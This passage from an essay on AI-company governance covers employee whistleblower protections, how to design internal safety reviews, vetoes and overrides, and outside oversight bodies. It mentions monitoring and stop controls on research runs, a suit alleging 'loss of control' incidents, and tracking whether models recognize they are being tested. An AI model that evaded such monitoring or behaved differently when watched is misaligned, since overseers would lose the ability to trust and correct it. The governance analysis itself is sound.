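Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, their former colleagues can't see the evidence. They know that three people who worked closely with outside safety organizations lost their jobs and say they followed the norms of the time. Anyone who does similar work now has to guess what is allowed, and the safest choice is to say less.

A small risk of being fired can be enough to keep an employee silent. For example, an engineer might stand to lose shares worth $2 million if the company fired her. If she sees a 5 percent chance that speaking frankly to an assessor would get her fired, her expected loss is $100,000, while the benefit of a safer model goes mostly to other people. She may stay silent even if the company has never punished anyone for speaking and never intends to.

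A company can still fire employees who mishandle secrets. If raising a safety concern protected people from every other rule, anyone facing dismissal could raise one first. But a company that fires a known critic for another reason has to do more to keep other employees speaking up. It can publish what employees may share with outsiders, and give the evidence behind the firing to someone independent who can tell employees whether the rule existed beforehand. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on what employees may share.

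Reorganizations can also make staff uneasy, even when nobody is fired. In August 2026, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded Preparedness, its central team for assessing catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper did not withdraw its story.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior people who each handle one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. It is unclear whether a central team still combines their assessments. If not, a biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist could each find a model barely acceptable without anyone asking whether the combined risk is acceptable. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds that several people concerned with safety or ethics had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems.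 People leave companies for many reasons, but an employee with a concern may no longer know whom to tell.

### Legal protection for people who speak

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticize the company, a practice OpenAI dropped. "A Right to Warn" argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangers of AI broke no law.

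They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also wanted companies to support open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

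California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned part of this into law. It protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report anything they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law forbids contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and regularly inform their officers and directors.

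The law puts a heavier burden on the company than the labor board's test does. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

But the protection depends on whom she tells. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her own superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't mention journalists or embedded assessors. Another law or her contract might protect the engineer who tells Apollo about a shortened test, but she can't count on SB 53. It also wouldn't help a product designer who worries that a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated, because she doesn't manage catastrophic risks and isn't reporting one.

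The attorney general can act on what he learns. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI may rebut these allegations in court, but the suit gives employees a reason to think that a report to the state could have consequences.

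### Answers that should worry a judge

A company can answer most of these questions without revealing a trade secret.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| What could the challengers examine? | Only the finished model, with the access a customer has |
| Whom could they talk to? | People the company chose, with no confidential way for others to reach them |
| Who had the last word on their report? | The company approved the text |
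| Can they describe the limits on their work? | No, the contract is confidential |
| What happened to the last employee who objected? | She left, and her colleagues can't say which rule she broke |
| Where can an employee go if her manager dismisses a concern? | Only to people who report to the same executive |

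## Designing a review that can change the outcome

People who set up a review have an advantage over those who judge one later, because they can decide its dates, powers and records before anyone knows what the reviewers will find. Once the reviewers report a bad result, executives who want to protect a launch have a reason to read every rule narrowly.

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier laid out many of the options without recommending a single design. They listed five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. More recent work, including procedures that OpenAI has published, adds detail on timing and evidence.

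### When the review starts

A company can hold one review just before release, start reviewing at the design stage, or review the model each time it is about to get more freedom. One late review is cheapest and examines the real product, but by then the company may have made promises it doesn't want to break. Reviewers who start early can still change the architecture, but they see only a design, and engineers may later treat approval of the design as approval of what they built.

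Under the procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), employees can give a model in internal use access to Slack, the company's code and more of the internet, so a lot can go wrong before release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A review held only before public release would have come too late for the employees already using the model.

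OpenAI's account leaves open who settles a doubtful case. The determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee. A company could send the group every hard case or none and still satisfy that wording. A designer can replace "may" with triggers that require the group's review, such as a model more capable than those already on sale or a request from a single reviewer.

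Several reviews take more staff and time than one, and OpenAI accepts that its process slows releases. Each group of reviewers can also leave a problem for the other to catch. For example, the research reviewers might assume that the release reviewers will look for leaks of customer documents, while the release reviewers see the earlier approval and assume someone has already looked. To prevent this, each approval can list the questions it leaves unanswered and name the person who must answer them before the next stage.

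### What evidence the reviewers receive

If the product team chooses what to send the reviewers, the reviewers see the product as the team does. A fixed list of tests is harder to slant and makes releases easier to compare, but engineers learn to build for the tests. The company can also require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

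For the invented assistant, the scope might be business customers who use document search, and the objective might be that no customer can obtain another's documents. The team might argue that the assistant searches with the permissions of whoever is logged in, that skilled testers tried for two weeks to get around this and failed, and that a monitor would catch any leak within an hour. A reviewer can ask what would make each step false. The first step would fail, for example, if the assistant kept a shared memory of its earlier answers. The team would have to resolve that problem before the launch, whereas without a safety case the reviewers would have had to prove that the product was dangerous.

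OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable. Its September guidelines recommend tracking whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and setting thresholds that block training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a company publishes a threshold in advance, its executives can't quietly lower it after seeing the result. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company that wants a safety case for a release has to work out the rest itself.

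Safety cases can become ritual too. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so had missed the main dangers. He recommended making the documents shorter and calling them "risk cases". Renaming them won't stop people from choosing arguments to fit the answer they want. Companies would probably do better to give reviewers the raw results along with the argument, and to pay someone to write the best case against release.

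The designer also has to specify which evidence is required before anyone decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a wide range of sources for its risk assessments, including tests, outside research, experts, post-release monitoring and incident investigations. A reviewer is in a stronger position if she can refuse to start until she has particular items. Who else gets the findings also matters. In its first framework, which *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes, OpenAI planned to send reports to its leadership and its board at the same time. This gives directors more to read, but executives can't soften bad news before the board sees it.

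### Who appoints and removes the reviewers

Executives know which employees are competent and can appoint reviewers quickly, but those reviewers then owe their positions to the people whose plans they judge. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in this position. A board is less involved in the launch, although busy directors may simply appoint whomever the executives suggest. An outside body is the least involved but also knows the least about who can do the work.

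Rules on removal probably affect reviewers more than rules on appointment, because a reviewer who has the job thinks about keeping it. A single non-renewable three-year term gives her much less reason to please anyone, but the company loses her when she knows its systems best. The board can keep the right to dismiss her early and record its reason if it does. OpenAI has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors. A company could apply similar rules to its own reviewers, for example by barring them from joining a product team for a year after approving that team's launch.

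Managers who can't remove a reviewer can still deny her staff or leave another reviewer's position vacant. Fixing the review's budget for the whole term and requiring the board to fill vacancies within 30 days makes both harder.

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett also proposed a separate team to continually assess how a company manages risk. The team would report directly to the board and be independent of senior management. It would check that the people deciding whether to launch the assistant had the time, evidence and powers that the rules promised them, but it wouldn't make the decision itself. Whistleblowers could also come to the team. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds cost and friction, that little empirical evidence supports its benefits, and that its value depends on auditors being willing to find fault.

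### What happens without approval

If the reviewers haven't approved the assistant by June 12, the company can launch it, wait, or pass the decision to someone else.

OpenAI already stops some of its research by default. Help Net Security reports that when monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to ITHome, a central "Control Room" can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. For releases, however, OpenAI's leadership can go ahead without the advisory group's opinion. An hour's pause in research is far less disruptive than a postponed launch, which partly justifies the difference, but a release is also harder to undo, especially if users can download the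 model.

If the company must wait for the reviewers before it launches, slow reviewers can block a launch without ever giving a reason. One answer is to send any case still undecided after a deadline, say ten working days from when the file is complete, to a board committee. The launch still waits, but the reviewers can't hold it up by doing nothing.

Reviewers can also have too much work. Suppose three reviewers each have 20 working days in a month and together receive 40 proposals, each of which takes two days to read properly. They have time for only 30. Since nothing ships without their approval, managers will press them to approve the other ten without a proper reading. The company can hire a fourth reviewer or send only risky proposals for full review. If it sends only risky ones, product teams will try to get their proposals classified as low risk, so the reviewers should also read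 a random sample of those that skipped full review.

### How to write an override

Someone can usually override the reviewers' veto, whatever form it takes, but the designer of the review can require that person to explain the decision. The explanation should name one individual as responsible and include the objection in the reviewer's own words, the reason for going ahead, and the finding that would have changed the decision. The override should also expire, so that a fault the company tolerated for a month doesn't become permanent by neglect.

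A company can require a second signature on an override from a director whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. This takes longer, and each signer may assume that the other has checked the details. Lawyers may resist any written reason, since an injured customer could later use it in court. If they lose that argument, they will tend to write something like "Leadership has considered the remaining risk and finds it acceptable", which would fit any product. The board can send back an override whose reasoning isn't specific to the case. Before the override takes effect, the objector can confirm that the written reason describes her objection fairly.

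### What to log and who reads it

A log of final decisions is easy to keep, but it omits proposals that teams withdrew and objections that reviewers dropped. A fuller log includes both, with the drafts and dates. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of what its AI agents do, and a company can store its review log the same way so nobody can edit an old plan later.

Engineers write less candidly as more people can read what they write. One compromise is to show the full log to the board's committee, the internal auditors and an outside assessor, and to publish a summary some months later. The assessor needs to choose which cases to examine. If the company chooses, she will see its best ones, and if it sends her 2,000 pages at once, she may read only the summary.

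### A one-page decision record

Each decision in the log can start with a single page. This one is for the assistant, which the invented company had planned to release on June 12.

| Entry | What the company wrote |
|---|---|
| Plan before review, signed May 4 | Release to all 40,000 business customers on June 12, with document search switched on |
| Finding that would stop it | Any way to see another customer's documents |
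| Objection 1, red team, June 5 | Three ordinary requests revealed another customer's documents |
| Response to 1 | Accepted. Engineers will separate the customers' search indexes, and the red team will retest on June 19 |
| Objection 2, safety reviewer, June 8 | The assistant misstates contract deadlines, so it should refuse to answer questions about them |
| Response to 2 | Rejected. Each answer links to the contract, and we expect fewer than 40 complaints a month |
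| Decision, June 9 | Postpone to June 26 and release only if the retest finds no leak. Deadline answers stay |
| Decider | Dana Reyes, head of product, who overrode the safety reviewer on objection 2 |
| Date for checking who was right | September 28, using complaints from July and August and a replay of real requests |

Reyes made a prediction that could be wrong. If customers send 90 complaints in July, the safety reviewer was right, and the next person to override her will have to explain why she is wrong this time.

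The first objection is harder to check because the company acted on it. If no documents leak over the summer, the repair may have worked, or few customers may have phrased a request in a way that would have caused a leak. Engineers can find out by running the old version in a sealed environment on a sample of the summer's requests and counting the leaks. Without this test, the company will learn only whether the objections that executives rejected were right, and reviewers who prevented harm may seem to have worried over nothing.

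Such a record would also help outsiders interpret OpenAI's recent releases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after the company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had written down the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed in September, a reader could check whether its successor met the same standard or a lower one.

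### How companies can game the record

Once outsiders count reversals, a company can stage them. It can add a feature it never meant to ship to the May plan, then drop it when the red team objects. A signed plan doesn't prevent this, because the decoy is in the plan. Comparing the plan with older code, budgets and customer contracts works better, since a decoy rarely has months of engineering behind it. Weighting each reversal by its cost also helps, provided the estimate comes from a sales forecast made before the objection. A target of, say, two reversals a year would give managers a reason to stage them.

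Required dissent has a similar weakness, because a box labeled "dissenting view" will soon contain something like "Some reviewers noted that risks remain." Asking for longer statements or rotating the job of dissenter doesn't fix this. Nemeth's experiments suggest that colleagues gain little from objections that somebody was told to make. The company can instead let reviewers leave the box blank but ask them to write down what they tried and what they had no time to try. These notes help the next tester even if nobody disagrees.

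Private forecasts are harder to fake. Before discussing the assistant, the safety reviewer might put the chance of a leak within 90 days at 20 percent and the head of product at 2 percent. The auditors score each forecast by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a leak as 1 and no leak as 0. Lower scores are better. If there is a leak, the reviewer scores 0.64 and the head of product 0.96. If there is no leak, the reviewer scores 0.04 and the head of product 0.0004.

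One launch is weak evidence of who has better judgment. If such leaks happen in a fifth of launches, the reviewer will average 0.16 and the head of product about 0.19, and it would take many launches to tell a gap that small from luck. Forecasts are therefore suited to faults that turn up fairly often, but they can't show who is right about a catastrophe that neither person expects to see in her career.

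Moving the argument outside the review is the hardest form of evasion to prevent. The head of product can ask the red team over lunch what it plans to say and persuade it to stay silent. A company's software can block a launch until the review record is complete, but that guarantees only that a record exists. The outside assessor has a better chance of learning about such conversations if she can choose which testers to interview and keep their names out of her report.

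### The case against strong vetoes

This section assumes that reviewers should be able to stop a release, but there are serious objections to that. Delaying a product can hurt people who would have benefited from it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 US law that required drug makers to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. The number of new drugs each year fell by more than half, and he judged that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists attributed part of the fall to a wider slowdown in drug research, but even a smaller effect would mean that some patients waited for medicines that would have helped them.

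Reviewers also face lopsided incentives. Suppose a product would bring its users $100 million in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so on these numbers the company should release it. But a reviewer who approves it may lose her career if the harm occurs, while if she blocks it, nobody will blame her for benefits that users never knew they missed. She can protect herself by blocking it or demanding another round of tests.

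A veto may also shift responsibility to the reviewers. An executive who knows they can stop a bad launch has less reason to look for problems herself, and after an accident she can say that the safety team approved it. Engineers may relax for the same reason, so a company that strengthens the veto could end up building its product less carefully.

These objections are better arguments for limiting a veto than for abolishing it. The company can require both the executive and the reviewers to sign, so that their approval never replaces her judgment. It can also check blocked releases as carefully as approved ones, by recording the expected downsides of each delay and reviewing that estimate later. For most faults, a short hold with an appeal to a board committee seems enough. A block that no executive can lift is easier to defend for a few grave findings that the company named in advance, because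 the reviewers then decide only whether the finding is present, not how much risk the company should accept.

### Backing from outside the company

The same executives who accept these rules can usually repeal them. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Several outside arrangements exist or are planned, and they differ in whether anyone would test the effect of a company's review or only confirm that it has one.

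Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so nobody can yet see how the auditors will work. If they only confirm that a company followed its written procedure, the company will pass even if that procedure lets executives ignore every objection. Courts have made that mistake with grievance procedures. Auditors would learn more by picking several releases themselves and comparing the plan before each review with what the company released.

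Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" under the accord. An assessor could take that to mean testing whether a control has ever changed a release. But a company could also meet the commitment with a check that its monitoring software works, which would be useful but would not show whether executives listen to their reviewers.

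Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they first wanted federal oversight and that their model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. But most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and answers to a government agency. A body that companies can leave would lack much of FINRA's power. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

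李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the body's planned tasks include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, accrediting auditors and specifying how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises. The last task comes closest to testing whether objections change decisions, because a standard could require companies to show what they did about each one. The founders haven't decided whether the body will run tests itself. In line with Meyer and Rowan's argument, one person who had worked with an earlier industry group told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to answer public worry, and that these don't necessarily solve the problem.

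Dario Amodei's proposals of November 2026 go further. KTVU reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A regulator with that power would test the model directly instead of having to trust the company's review. Executives would also have a reason to take their own reviewers seriously, since a fault the reviewers missed could lead the government to block the release. The regulator could still be slow or defensive, as anyone with a strong veto can be. Congress has not given anyone this power.

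Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each limit. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a good safety case does. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI also wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify its published figures.

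Both proposals concern the most capable models. A business assistant that leaks contracts could be far less capable than those, so whether it goes on sale on June 12 would still depend on the company's own reviewers.
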